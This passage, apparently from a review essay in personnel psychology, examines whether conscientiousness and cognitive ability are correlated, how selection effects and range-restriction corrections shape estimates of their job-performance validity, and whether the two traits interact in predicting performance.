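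The other way to test for selection is to study an unselected sample. *The association between personality and cognitive ability* (Rammstedt, Danner and Martin, 2016) used a random sample of German adults aged 16 to 65, drawn from local population registers. The participants took literacy and numeracy tests, which mostly measure general ability, and many of them filled in a short personality questionnaire two years later. Conscientiousness correlated at −.09 with literacy and −.08 with numeracy, or −.12 and −.10 after correction for measurement error. Very conscientious people in particular tended to score lower.

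If the negative correlation arose from studying only students, it should be weaker in a sample that isn't limited to students, and stronger among highly educated people than among others. Rammstedt and colleagues found no sign that it varied with education, so the selection of students can't be the whole explanation.

The sample was somewhat selected, since only 3,758 of the original 5,465 participants returned for the second interview. Those who returned may have been more able and more conscientious than those who didn't. But if each trait correlated at .2 with returning, then by the formula this selection would change the correlation between the traits by only about −.02.

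Age may matter more. The regressions controlled for education and employment but not age. People tend to become more conscientious during early adulthood, while older adults tend to do worse on tests like these. If age correlated at .2 with conscientiousness and −.2 with ability, that would produce a correlation of −.04 between the two traits, nearly half of what the researchers found.

The negative correlation in the German data held only among people in full-time work. Rammstedt and colleagues interpret this as compensation, since less able workers may need to be more conscientious to do their jobs well, though they add that lower-skilled occupations may just have more conscientious workers. Both traits also help people to get and keep full-time jobs, but this selection can't explain why Rammstedt and colleagues found a negative correlation when they analysed everyone. Sorting people into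 two groups doesn't change the correlation in the whole population. In the university example, the correlation is −.47 among the students and also among the rejected applicants, but zero when the two groups are combined.

### Whom people compare themselves with

Selection can also affect the results through the comparisons people make when they rate themselves. To decide whether "I work hard" describes them, people need some idea of how hard others work, and they probably get it from classmates, colleagues and friends. A junior doctor who works sixty hours a week may feel lazy in a hospital where everyone else works seventy.

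Suppose that people report only how their conscientiousness differs from the average of their peers. Their answers then reflect differences within groups but not between them. If both traits influence which school or job people end up in, able people tend to have conscientious peers and so rate themselves too harshly. The covariance between reported conscientiousness and ability in the whole population then equals the covariance within the groups, which selection has already lowered. So a random sample of the population doesn't remove the problem, because respondents still compare themselves with the people around them.

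Two unrelated traits would appear to correlate at −.11 if the population were sorted into an upper and a lower half and the figures in the right-hand column of the table held. Rammstedt and colleagues found a similar correlation, but the match is weak evidence because it depends on an invented figure of .4. The same process could produce what looks like compensation among the German pupils. Pupils in academically selective schools have hard-working classmates, so they may have come to see themselves as lazier without working any less.

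People compare themselves with groups sorted on both conscientiousness and ability. This matters because if schools and employers sorted on ability alone, comparison with peers would weaken a real positive correlation between the traits but couldn't reverse it. It could hide the correlation completely only if everyone's peers were exactly as able as they were.

Ratings by other people are an alternative, but they share some of these faults. Peer ratings correlated at .38 with self-ratings on the short questionnaire from which Friedrich and Schütz took their two statements, so the self-ratings contain real information. However, friends and colleagues mostly belong to the same circles as the person they are rating, and may use the same standard. Teachers see a wider range of children but also know their marks, and may well assume that the child who gets everything right tries hardest. A positive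 correlation between teachers' ratings and IQ would therefore be hard to interpret.

Still, teachers' ratings seem to measure more than intelligence. A representative sample of 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936 took an IQ test at 11, and a few years later their teachers rated their dependability, a trait close to conscientiousness. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of this sample in which low IQ and low dependability both predicted death before 66, and children low on both had the highest risk. If the teachers had only been judging intelligence, their ratings would probably have added little to the test's prediction.

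Behavioural tasks don't depend on whom people compare themselves with. A researcher can time how long a child persists with a difficult puzzle, or count how many errors an adult finds when checking a page. But able children may persist longer because they are making progress, and able adults may find more errors without looking any harder. Such tasks would tend to exaggerate the link between conscientiousness and ability, so the true correlation probably lies between the one they give and the one a questionnaire gives. A fair measure of conscientiousness would need a task so easy that ability made no difference, such as returning a form on time.

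A more basic objection, that the comparison makes no sense, depends on defining ability as performance on tests and personality as how people describe themselves. The psychologist Colin DeYoung rejects this division in *Intelligence and Personality*. The way psychologists usually measure a trait is not part of the trait itself. They could also ask people how well they reason and observe whether people keep their desks tidy.

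Psychologists use questionnaires to measure intellect, the part of openness that the chapter links most strongly to intelligence, so self-reports can correlate well above zero with ability tests. If self-report hides a link between conscientiousness and ability, the cause must be specific to conscientiousness, such as the influence of peers on what people count as hard work.

### Effort on ability tests

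Research participants often have little reason to do their best on ability tests. Conscientious people may try harder anyway, and so score higher than others of the same ability. This would raise the measured correlation and could make a truly negative one look like zero.

Effort can considerably affect test scores. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments, with 2,008 participants in all, that offered material rewards to randomly chosen participants. The rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly ten IQ points. They had larger effects on people with lower initial scores, so the average may overstate the effect on university students.

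A rough calculation shows how much this could change the correlation. Suppose that test-takers who expect no reward lose between 0 and 1.28 standard deviations on their scores through lack of effort, with the losses spread evenly over that range and averaging 0.64. Suppose also that these losses correlate at −.3 with conscientiousness. Conscientiousness would then correlate with test scores at about .10, even if it were unrelated to ability.

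Any advantage conscientious people get from trying harder should disappear when much depends on the result, because nearly everyone then makes an effort. Rikoon and colleagues found some support for this in earlier research. Five of the studies they reviewed reported significant correlations more negative than −.10, and in four of them the participants were taking the tests as job applicants. The fifth didn't report the stakes. Among Rikoon and colleagues' own students, for whom the results had no consequences, the correlation was small and positive.

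But job applicants differ from volunteers in other ways. Employers may already have screened them, and applicants have an obvious reason to describe themselves as conscientious. Some low-stakes studies also find a negative correlation. Rammstedt and colleagues found theirs among people who received 50 euros for taking part, with no job or grade at stake. *Integrity, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism, and Ability* (Wood, 2011) reports a negative correlation between conscientiousness and crystallized ability among both 211 job applicants and 317 online volunteers. Effort probably shifts the correlation somewhat, but it doesn't explain why some studies find a negative correlation and others a positive one.

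An experiment could measure the effect directly by giving everyone the same questionnaire and paying a randomly chosen half for good scores on the ability test. Both halves would contain the same kinds of people, so selection couldn't explain any difference between their correlations.

Conscientious people might also lose marks on timed tests by working slowly and checking their answers. That could hide a real positive correlation, which differences in effort could not do. Wood tested this by recording how long the volunteers took. More conscientious volunteers spent slightly longer on the fluid test, but Wood concluded that slower work did not explain the negative correlations with ability.

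### How large a hidden correlation could be

Selection and comparison with peers could most plausibly hide a real positive correlation, but their effects don't simply add up. If everyone in a study belongs to the same peer group, comparing themselves with the group average lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

The formula for selection also limits how large a correlation sorting can hide. However finely people are sorted into schools and jobs, the limit is a × c, where a and c are the two traits' correlations with the admission score used to sort people. If both are .4, the limit is .16. Hiding a correlation of .30 would require both to be about .55 and everyone in a group to have the same admission score.

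Few institutions depend that heavily on conscientiousness. Among the students Rikoon and colleagues studied, conscientiousness correlated at .26 with university grades, and general ability predicted grades about equally well. Sorting by grades could therefore hide a correlation of at most about .07. In the German survey, education was more closely related to ability, with a standardised regression coefficient of about .45. Even if education depended on conscientiousness as strongly as those grades did, sorting by education could hide a correlation of at most about .12.

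Most studies probably fall short of these limits, because sorting is imperfect and people don't judge themselves only against their peers. In low-stakes studies, extra effort by conscientious people would also offset part of the loss. A hidden correlation of .05 to .10 is quite possible, and .15 is a generous upper limit. At .15, about 548 of every 1,000 people in the abler half would also be in the more conscientious half, compared with 500 if the traits were unrelated.

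## What each trait adds in predicting job performance

Even if conscientiousness and ability correlate at .15, each can improve a prediction of job performance based on the other. In every major set of estimates since 1998, adding a conscientiousness measure to an ability test improves the prediction by a similar, modest amount. Researchers disagree much more about how well ability predicts performance. Their estimates of the correlation have fallen from .51 to .22, and some think much of that fall is a mistake.

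### The 1998 estimates

A 1991 meta-analysis by the psychologists Murray Barrick and Michael Mount found that conscientiousness predicted job performance in every occupational group they examined. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It gave operational validities of .51 for tests of general mental ability and .31 for conscientiousness questionnaires, taking the second figure from a 1995 paper by Mount and Barrick. An operational validity is an estimate of how strongly applicants' scores correlate with their later performance. Researchers calculate it by correcting the observed correlation for errors in rating performance and, where they think it justified, for range restriction.

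The validity of .51 for cognitive ability comes from a study for the US Department of Labor that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. That figure applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up over 60% of American jobs. The same study found .58 for professional and managerial jobs but only .23 for completely unskilled ones. If conscientiousness has a validity of .31 in all jobs, it predicts performance in unskilled work better than cognitive ability does.

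How well the two measures predict performance together depends on three correlations. Call ability's correlation with performance r₁, conscientiousness's correlation with performance r₂, and the correlation between the two traits r₁₂. In the weighted sum of scores that predicts performance best, conscientiousness gets a weight of

(r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

The numerator takes away the part of conscientiousness's correlation with performance that it would have merely by going along with ability. Ability's weight has the same form, with r₁ and r₂ exchanged. Multiplying each weight by that trait's correlation with performance and adding the results gives the square of R, the correlation between the weighted sum and performance:

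R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Schmidt and Hunter set r₁₂, the correlation between cognitive ability and conscientiousness, at zero, so R² is .51² + .31², or about .36, and R is .60. Adding conscientiousness therefore raises the validity by .09, or 18%, over cognitive ability alone.

They also show how to convert a gain in validity into a gain in output by multiplying it by the standard deviation of workers' output and the average score of the people hired. In skilled jobs the standard deviation is 32% of average output. An employer who hires the top half of applicants gets people whose scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The conscientiousness questionnaire then adds .09 × 32% × 0.8, or about 2.3%, to output per worker, on top of the 13% or so from the ability test.

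Schmidt and Hunter calculated the .60 using a zero correlation between the two traits, which they took from earlier research. The .60 therefore can't be evidence that the traits are unrelated, though people sometimes cite it as such.

### Why the corrections may have been too large

A good deal of the .51 comes from the correction for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that researchers had often corrected far too much. Their own estimates for many selection methods were .10 to .20 lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained the argument for a wider audience in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

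The correction requires knowing how much less employees' scores vary than applicants' scores do. Researchers express this as a ratio, u, the standard deviation among employees divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If the correlation among employees is r, and the employer hired on the test alone, the correlation among applicants is

r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²)).

When u is 1, nothing changes. When u is .67, a correlation of .31 becomes .44, so a mistake about u matters a lot.

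Most of the studies in these meta-analyses can't supply a value of u. About 80% are "concurrent", meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have scored. In a "predictive" study, researchers usually test applicants and later collect performance ratings for those the employer hired, so they can compare the scores of the people hired with those of all the applicants. Meta-analysts usually took the average u from the studies that reported it, nearly all predictive, and applied it to the rest.

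This would be reasonable if the scores had narrowed equally in both kinds of study. But in a predictive study the employer has often used the test to choose people, whereas in a concurrent study the employer chose them by some other means before the test arrived. Suppose the employer ranked applicants by some other score, which correlates with the test at z. Then

u² = 1 − kz²,

where k is again the share of the variance in that other score that hiring removes, .64 when the employer takes the top half. Sackett and colleagues report that different kinds of selection method almost always correlate below .50. At .50, u is .92, and the correction would raise .31 only to about .34. To bring u down to .67, the employer's original method would have to correlate with the test at .93, which is nearly the same as having used the test itself. Even an employer who took only the top tenth would need a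 correlation of .81.

The figure of .51 comes from John Hunter's analysis of the Department of Labor data. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled employees from many jobs and treated their variation as the variation among applicants. The pooled standard deviation was about 50% larger than the average within a single study, which gave him a u of .67. But people who apply for a particular job, such as electrician, are more alike than the workforce as a whole. An earlier study by Sackett and Ostgaard found that they vary about 10% less than applicants for all jobs together.

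Two reanalyses suggest that Hunter's ratio is too low. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the technical reports behind his data and calculated .77. Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that reducing the pooled variation by 10% raises this to .86. Sackett and colleagues also repeated Hunter's method, with the same reduction, on newer data from the same test. The old and new data sets each cover about 38,000 people. In the new one, the estimated variation among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees, a u of about .94.

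Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of cognitive ability at .31 without correcting for range restriction, because they hold that no correction is better than a poorly founded one. By the formula above, a u of .94 would raise the estimate to .33, and a u of .86 would raise it to .35. Their estimate is therefore probably a little low, as they more or less concede, but even the corrected figures are well below .51.

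### What the critics say

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions in which the range of scores narrows considerably even among existing employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, agreed that these conditions exist but thought they were too uncommon to apply to most of the studies.

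In a second critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They also pointed out that u varies by trait, at around .70 for ability tests and .90 for personality questionnaires, so leaving both uncorrected would understate the validity of ability much more than that of conscientiousness. This is a fair objection to any comparison of the two. With those ratios, the revised validity of ability rises from .31 to .42, while that of conscientiousness, which Sackett and colleagues put at .21, rises only to .23. Together they would predict performance at about .48.

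For studies without applicants' scores, Oh and colleagues recommend using applicant norms for the national workforce, adjusted downwards. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, report that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools inflates estimates, so the size of the adjustment matters a good deal.

Both sides of the debate over whether predictive and concurrent studies differ cite the same 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh and colleagues quote its statement that the two designs give roughly equal validities. Sackett and colleagues quote the rest of the sentence, which adds that validities are lower when the employer used the test for hiring. The figures were .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and .26 where the employer used it. We would expect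 this pattern if using a test narrows the range of scores. However, Sackett and colleagues describe these as figures for ability tests, while another review gives the same three numbers for personality scales, so they are unreliable evidence about either.

In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argues more broadly that employers select for ability even when they don't test for it, by looking at education and interviewing, and that people drift towards jobs that suit their abilities. The people in any one occupation are therefore more alike in ability than people in general.

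This is surely right, but how much it matters depends on the question. An employer wants to know how well a test distinguishes among actual applicants, and most of the sorting Kulikowski describes happens before anyone applies. Someone who wants to know how much ability matters for doing a job at all also has to consider the people who never applied. For that purpose, even a perfect estimate for applicants would be too low. Kulikowski also objects that the .51 is for jobs of medium complexity while the .31 mixes jobs of all kinds, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

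Supervisors' ratings may also be a poor standard. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, review how well ability predicts other outcomes. For example, it predicts how well people aim and shoot a handgun better than it predicts supervisors' ratings of their overall performance. Sackett and colleagues accept that ability may matter more for learning a job and for particular technical tasks. They cite US Army research in which observers checked off each step as soldiers did set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio. Such tests measure maximum performance, so ability should matter more in them than in supervisors' ratings.

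The dispute has continued. In *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected to comparing a validity corrected for range restriction with one that isn't, and to ranking traits, such as ability, against methods, such as interviews, which can measure several traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that they had meant something narrower by "conservative estimation" and that most of the objections were unrelated to it. In September 2025, six of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which argues for keeping the tests in hiring and admissions.

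Neither side has conceded, but the lower estimates have the better evidence. The case for .51 relies on Hunter's ratio of .67, and his method shows much less range restriction in newer data of the same kind.

### Estimates from this century

The data behind the .51 are also at least 50 years old. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues reported an early estimate of .23 for the validity of ability, based on 113 studies carried out since 2000. The published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024), covers 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16, and correction raised it to .22. This time the researchers corrected for range restriction, but only in the predictive studies.

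The decline might be real. Sackett and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, and that employers now judge people more on teamwork and helping colleagues, which depend less on ability. Critics suspected instead that many recent researchers wanted to promote a new test by showing that it improved on ability tests, which would favour samples where ability predicted performance poorly. Sackett and colleagues found that ability had about the same validity in studies that reported such an improvement, studies that tested for one but didn't find it, and studies that didn't test for one.

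The table shows how well the two traits together predict performance under each set of estimates. The rows use different correlations between the traits, including .15, a generous upper limit for any hidden correlation.

| Correlation between the traits | 1998 estimates (.51 and .31) | Revised estimates (.31 and .21) | Ability estimate from this century (.22 and .21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | .51 | .31 | .22 |
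| 0 | .60 | .37 | .30 |
| .15 | .56 | .35 | .28 |
| .30 | .54 | .33 | .27 |
| .60 | .51 | .31 | .24 |

With the early estimate of .23 for ability, the two traits would predict performance at .31 rather than .30. If the traits are uncorrelated, conscientiousness adds .09, .06 or .08 to the validity, depending on the column. With the ratios that Oh and colleagues prefer, it adds .06. So the long argument about range restriction barely affects how much conscientiousness adds. Its share of the total has grown because the estimated validity of ability has fallen. Adding conscientiousness improved on the ability test alone by 18% with the 1998 figure, and by nearly 40% with the newest one.

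None of these validities is high. Under the revised estimates, about 60 of every 100 people in the upper half on ability would also be in the upper half on performance. Choosing people in the upper half on ability and conscientiousness combined would raise that to 62.

Validity also varies a lot across settings. Sackett and colleagues give standard deviations of .14 for the true validity of ability and .15 for that of conscientiousness. The bottom of the 80% credibility interval is .13 for ability and .02 for conscientiousness, so conscientiousness scores are almost useless in some workplaces. Questionnaires specifically about behaviour at work do better, with an average validity of .25 and almost no variation between settings.

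### How much of the evidence comes from real applicants

The estimate for conscientiousness has its own weakness. Employees filling in a researcher's questionnaire can admit to being untidy and easily distracted, but job applicants have a strong reason to hide it.

Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, reviewed 40 years of published studies and found that only about 12% had tested real applicants and then followed up their performance. Across 102 results from 23,305 people, the average uncorrected correlation between broad measures of conscientiousness and supervisors' performance ratings was .17. It was .18 among employees tested at the same time as they were rated and .16 among applicants rated later. That difference is well within what chance could produce, but only nine results came from applicants, so the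 true figure for them could easily be anywhere from .10 to .22.

Before corrections, conscientiousness correlates .17 with job performance, about the same as the .16 for ability in studies from this century. The two sets of studies differ in their dates and in how researchers chose them, but recent evidence suggests that a short personality questionnaire predicts supervisors' ratings about as well as an ability test.

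The similar figure for applicants is only partly reassuring. Watrin and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 50% of applicants distorted their answers. Distortion can decide who gets hired even when it is small on average. If a firm has 100 applicants for three vacancies, and the only three who exaggerate get the top three scores, everyone it hires will have been chosen on the basis of a false score.

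Applicants who exaggerate on a conscientiousness questionnaire could change what it measures without changing how well it predicts job performance. To exaggerate well, they have to work out what the employer is looking for, and Watrin and colleagues report that people with higher fluid and crystallized ability are better at it. Those people also tend to do better at work, so the questionnaire would still predict performance, but partly as a rough test of ability. Watrin and colleagues also cite evidence that conscientiousness scores correlate more strongly with ability when people fake.

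Conscientiousness would add less to an ability test if the two scores were more strongly correlated. At a correlation of .30, the gain under the revised estimates would shrink from .06 to .02. Among the studies that tested applicants and followed them up, Watrin and colleagues found none that had also measured ability, so every combined figure in the table joins correlations from different studies, mostly of people who weren't applicants.

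### When employers use other measures too

Employers seldom rely on only two measures. Sackett and colleagues also calculated the best weights for combining six, using both the older validity estimates and their own. The six include biodata (scored questions about a person's background), integrity tests (questions about honesty and reliability), and situational judgment tests (questions about what someone would do in a described situation at work).

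| Measure | Weight with older validities | Weight with revised validities |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .38 | .39 |
| Integrity test | .16 | .28 |
| Biodata | .06 | .26 |
| Ability test | .40 | .23 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .09 | −.04 |
| Situational judgment test | −.09 | −.13 |

The weight for conscientiousness falls to −.04, practically zero. That weight reflects only what the questionnaire adds once an employer has the other five scores, several of which partly measure the same thing, so a weight near zero doesn't mean the trait is unimportant. An integrity test, for example, has a validity of .31, against .21 for the conscientiousness questionnaire. If an employer used only those two and they correlated at .68, the questionnaire's weight would be zero, because its overlap with the integrity test would fully account for its validity of .21. When other overlapping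 measures are present, a lower correlation is enough to bring the weight to zero.

The negative sign is even less meaningful, and it is no reason to prefer less conscientious applicants. Sackett and colleagues took the correlations from separate meta-analyses, and a small change in any of them could turn −.04 positive.

The ability test also adds less under the revised validities. Giving it no weight reduced the validity of the whole set from .66 to .46 with the older validities, but reduces it only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same six methods and concludes that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all. Leaving them out also substantially reduces the gap between the rates at which employers would hire Black and white applicants.

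An employer who doesn't test cognitive ability can still measure it indirectly. Schmidt and Hunter report that ability correlates at .30 with structured interview scores and at .48 with scores on job knowledge tests. Good interviews very likely measure conscientiousness too. The weights for the two traits are useful for designing a hiring process, but they are a poor guide to how much either trait matters for the work.

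### From separate predictions to separate traits

Conscientiousness scores improve the prediction of job performance among people of equal measured ability. Two imperfect measures of the same trait can each improve the prediction, so this result doesn't prove that the questionnaire and the ability test measure different traits.

Suppose that a single trait correlates with performance at .40, and that two tests measure it, each with a reliability of .50. Each test then correlates with performance at .28, and the tests correlate with each other at .50. Using both gives a validity of .33 by the two-predictor formula. The second test helps because combining the two averages out some of the measurement error. A researcher who saw only the improvement from .28 to .33 might wrongly conclude that the second test measures a different trait.

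Conscientiousness and ability scores correlate near zero, so they are not two measures of one trait. Two tests of one trait would correlate substantially, as the two in the example do at .50. The evidence about jobs also shows that whatever the questionnaire measures besides ability is related to how people work, or at least to how their supervisors see them.

The fact that each trait adds to the prediction of job performance is very little evidence about whether the two are correlated. Conscientiousness stops adding anything only when its correlation with ability reaches r₂/r₁, which is conscientiousness's correlation with job performance divided by ability's. That ratio is .61 with the 1998 estimates, .68 with the revised ones and .95 with the newest figure for ability.

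Two traits can also predict performance separately without having separate causes. In the invented world where only sleep and a speed-drilling school affect ability and care, suppose that job performance is the sum of a person's two scores. Performance is then 150 for Ana and Chloe and 170 for Ben and Dev. Ability and care each correlate with performance at .71, and together they predict it perfectly, even though they share all their causes.

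These calculations also assume that the contributions of the two traits add together, so that conscientiousness helps a brilliant employee as much as a slow one. Researchers have tested this assumption separately.

Job performance in these studies mostly means a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree a good deal. Sackett and colleagues cite reliabilities of .61 for ratings of ordinary employees and .46 for ratings of managers. A supervisor may also reward a technician who finishes early by skipping a safety check, as long as nothing has gone wrong yet. The studies also mostly measure conscientiousness as a broad trait. Of the 132 correlations with job performance that Watrin and colleagues collected, 104 were for conscientiousness as a whole, 15 were for industriousness, and none were for cautiousness.

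## Whether high ability makes up for low conscientiousness

Predictions of job performance from ability and conscientiousness usually assume that the two effects add up. That could be wrong even if the traits are uncorrelated. Ability might be useless to people who never apply it, or it might let people perform well despite being disorganised.

Most of the evidence fits the view that ability and conscientiousness each add to performance, and that the effect of one doesn't depend on the other. One study reports that conscientiousness matters more for less able employees, but its results show this only among people who are already fairly conscientious. They don't suggest that able people can be careless without performing worse.

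### Three models

Let A stand for ability, C for conscientiousness and P for performance, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the traits are uncorrelated and that ability has a weight of .3 and conscientiousness .2, close to the revised validities of .31 and .21. The additive model is then

P = .3A + .2C.

The multiplicative model goes back to the psychologists Norman Maier and Victor Vroom, who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation. People who make no effort all perform badly, however able they are, and differences in ability start to matter only as effort rises. With conscientiousness in place of motivation, researchers usually test this by adding a product, called an interaction term:

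P = .3A + .2C + .1AC.

In the compensatory model, the product has the opposite sign:

P = .3A + .2C − .1AC.

The weight of conscientiousness now rises with ability (A) in the multiplicative model, where it is .2 + .1A, and falls in the compensatory one, where it is .2 − .1A. The .1 is invented. The table gives predicted performance for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

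| Ability | Conscientiousness | Additive | Multiplicative | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | .5 | .6 | .4 |
| High | Low | .1 | .0 | .2 |
| Low | High | −.1 | −.2 | .0 |
| Low | Low | −.5 | −.4 | −.6 |

In the additive model, going from low to high conscientiousness adds .4 to anyone's performance. In the multiplicative model, it adds .6 for able people and .2 for less able people. In the compensatory model, it adds .2 for able people and .6 for less able people.

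Some researchers call the additive model compensatory too, because a high score on one trait can offset a low score on the other. But in that model, conscientiousness helps able people as much as it helps anyone else.

### Early tests

In the 1990s, three studies suggested that a multiplicative model might predict performance better than an additive one. Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson (1998), in *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance*, checked this in four data sets, including Project A, a large US Army research programme. They detected interactions no more often than chance would produce. (At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is nothing to find.)

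Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1999), in *The joint relationship of conscientiousness and ability with performance*, tested whether high ability makes up for low conscientiousness in 146 managers, 103 sales representatives and another 121 managers. Adding an interaction term between ability and conscientiousness did not improve the prediction of supervisors' ratings in any of the three groups.

Samples of that size could easily miss a real interaction. In the multiplicative model above, the product accounts for only .1², or 1%, of the variance in performance. Measurement error makes the interaction harder to detect. When two traits are uncorrelated, the reliability of their product is roughly the reliability of one measure times that of the other, so two measures with reliabilities of .80 give a product with a reliability of .64. A study would then need about 1,060 people to have an 80% chance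 of detecting the interaction. Mount and colleagues had less than a 20% chance with the larger group of managers in their study.

The models are also hard to tell apart because their predictions differ most for people who are far from average on both traits, and few employees are. If the traits are uncorrelated, only about 25 people in 1,000 are at least one standard deviation above average in ability and at least one below average in conscientiousness, which would be about four in a group of 146 managers.

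### Pooling the studies

The obvious remedy is to pool many studies. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, found 57 suitable studies of ability, motivation and performance, but none had published all the statistics needed to test the interaction. They asked the original researchers for their data and were able to test it in 40 samples, with 8,507 people in total.

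The meta-analysis left out studies that used conscientiousness as the measure of motivation, because the trait also includes orderliness and dependability, which are not effort. It used measures closer to effort, such as achievement striving, work drive, goals and time spent on a task. It is therefore a good test of Maier and Vroom's theory but only an indirect test of whether conscientiousness and ability interact.

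The interaction between ability and motivation added little to the prediction of performance. After corrections for measurement error and range restriction, ability and motivation together correlated with performance at .56, and adding the interaction raised this to .58. Of the variance that the full model explained, ability accounted for 60.1%, motivation for 30.5% and the interaction for 9.4%. The uncorrected regression weight of ability was .22 among people with low motivation, .24 at average motivation and .25 at high motivation. A strong multiplicative effect would have produced a much steeper increase.

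The interaction was also inconsistent in direction. In 23 of 67 analyses, the weight of ability was at least .10 higher at high motivation than at low motivation. It was at least .10 lower in 17 and differed by less than .10 in the other 27.

Even the small overall gain is partly an artefact. Adding a term to a regression never makes it fit the same data worse, and even a useless term usually improves the fit slightly by chance, more so in a small sample. This may help explain why Van Iddekinge and colleagues found larger interactions in smaller studies. They suggest instead that a few extreme individuals may have driven those results.

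The interaction was largest in studies of task performance, meaning how well people do the core duties of their job. It accounted for 27.6% of the explained variance there, and the weight of ability rose from .02 to .12 as motivation increased. This is the multiplicative pattern, but it comes from only five samples totaling 700 people, and the confidence intervals for the two weights overlap almost completely.

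These results do not rule out a multiplicative effect among people who make almost no effort. Suppose that performance is exactly ability times effort, and that each has a standard deviation equal to 15% of its average. With the averages set at 1, and E for effort in standard deviations,

P = (1 + .15A)(1 + .15E) = 1 + .15A + .15E + .0225AE.

If ability and effort are unrelated and normally distributed, their product term accounts for only about 1% of the variance in performance, even though ability would be worthless without any effort. Employers tend to dismiss people who do no work, so studies of employees include few of them. Van Iddekinge and colleagues expected larger interactions in laboratory studies, partly because experimenters can create a wider range of motivation. But the interaction accounted for 2.3% of the explained variance in those studies, compared with 17.0% in studies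 of job performance. This counts against the multiplicative theory, though people who volunteer for an experiment probably make some effort too.

How supervisors use a rating scale also matters. If they give one extra point each time an employee's output doubles, the effects of ability and effort will add in the ratings even though they multiply in output. The difference could be important to an employer who cares about output, and ratings alone would not reveal it.

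### The case for compensation

Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues (2022), in *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability*, argue that earlier researchers looked for the wrong interaction. In their own data, they found support for a compensatory interaction in three of four groups of employees: 300 managers at a consumer goods company, 1,413 retail store managers and assistant managers, and 948 entry-level workers in food service and retail. They did not find support for it in the fourth group, 261 people newly hired for manufacturing jobs.

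They offer several reasons why earlier studies found no interaction. One is that most of those studies were designed to test the multiplicative theory, which predicts an interaction in the opposite direction. This isn't convincing by itself, because the usual test detects an interaction in either direction. But researchers had also assumed that the link between conscientiousness and performance was a straight line. If extra conscientiousness helps only up to a point, and that point depends on ability, a straight-line test could miss the interaction.

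Harris-Watson and colleagues also object that earlier studies often measured only parts of conscientiousness, such as dependability and the need for achievement. The evidence on this is mixed. Perry, Hunter and colleagues (2010), in *P = f (Conscientiousness × Ability)*, studied two samples of customer service representatives and found that the achievement facet interacted with ability in predicting task performance, but the whole trait and five other facets did not.

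One remaining objection is that the ratings Mount and colleagues used covered task performance but also other things, such as whether someone motivates colleagues. The other is that earlier studies added up raw answers, which can hide real interactions and create false ones. Harris-Watson and colleagues used only ratings of task performance, and most of their scores came from statistical models that allow for how extreme each question is.

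Harris-Watson and colleagues' equation includes the squares of conscientiousness (C) and ability (A) as well as their products. The crucial term, C² × A, lets the curve for conscientiousness bend differently at different levels of ability. This term was negative and statistically significant in the three supporting groups. They conclude that conscientiousness compensates for low to moderate ability, and that among very able people high conscientiousness may be unimportant or even harmful.

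The table shows the performance predicted from their published coefficients, in standard deviations, for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability. Low and high conscientiousness again mean one standard deviation below and above average, and very high means two above.

| Ability | Conscientiousness | Consumer goods managers | Store managers | Entry-level workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
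| High | Low | −.08 | −.04 | −.10 |
| High | High | .28 | .20 | .22 |
| High | Very high | −.14 | .20 | .20 |
| Low | Low | −.06 | −.14 | −.12 |
| Low | High | −.06 | −.06 | −.04 |
| Low | Very high | .00 | .10 | .12 |

The coefficients are rounded to two decimal places, so the predictions could be off by several hundredths, but the pattern is still clear. Between low and high conscientiousness, where about two-thirds of people fall, more able people gain between .24 and .36, while less able people gain at most .08. This is the multiplicative pattern, not the compensatory one. Less able people gain more only between high and very high conscientiousness, where more able people gain nothing or do worse.

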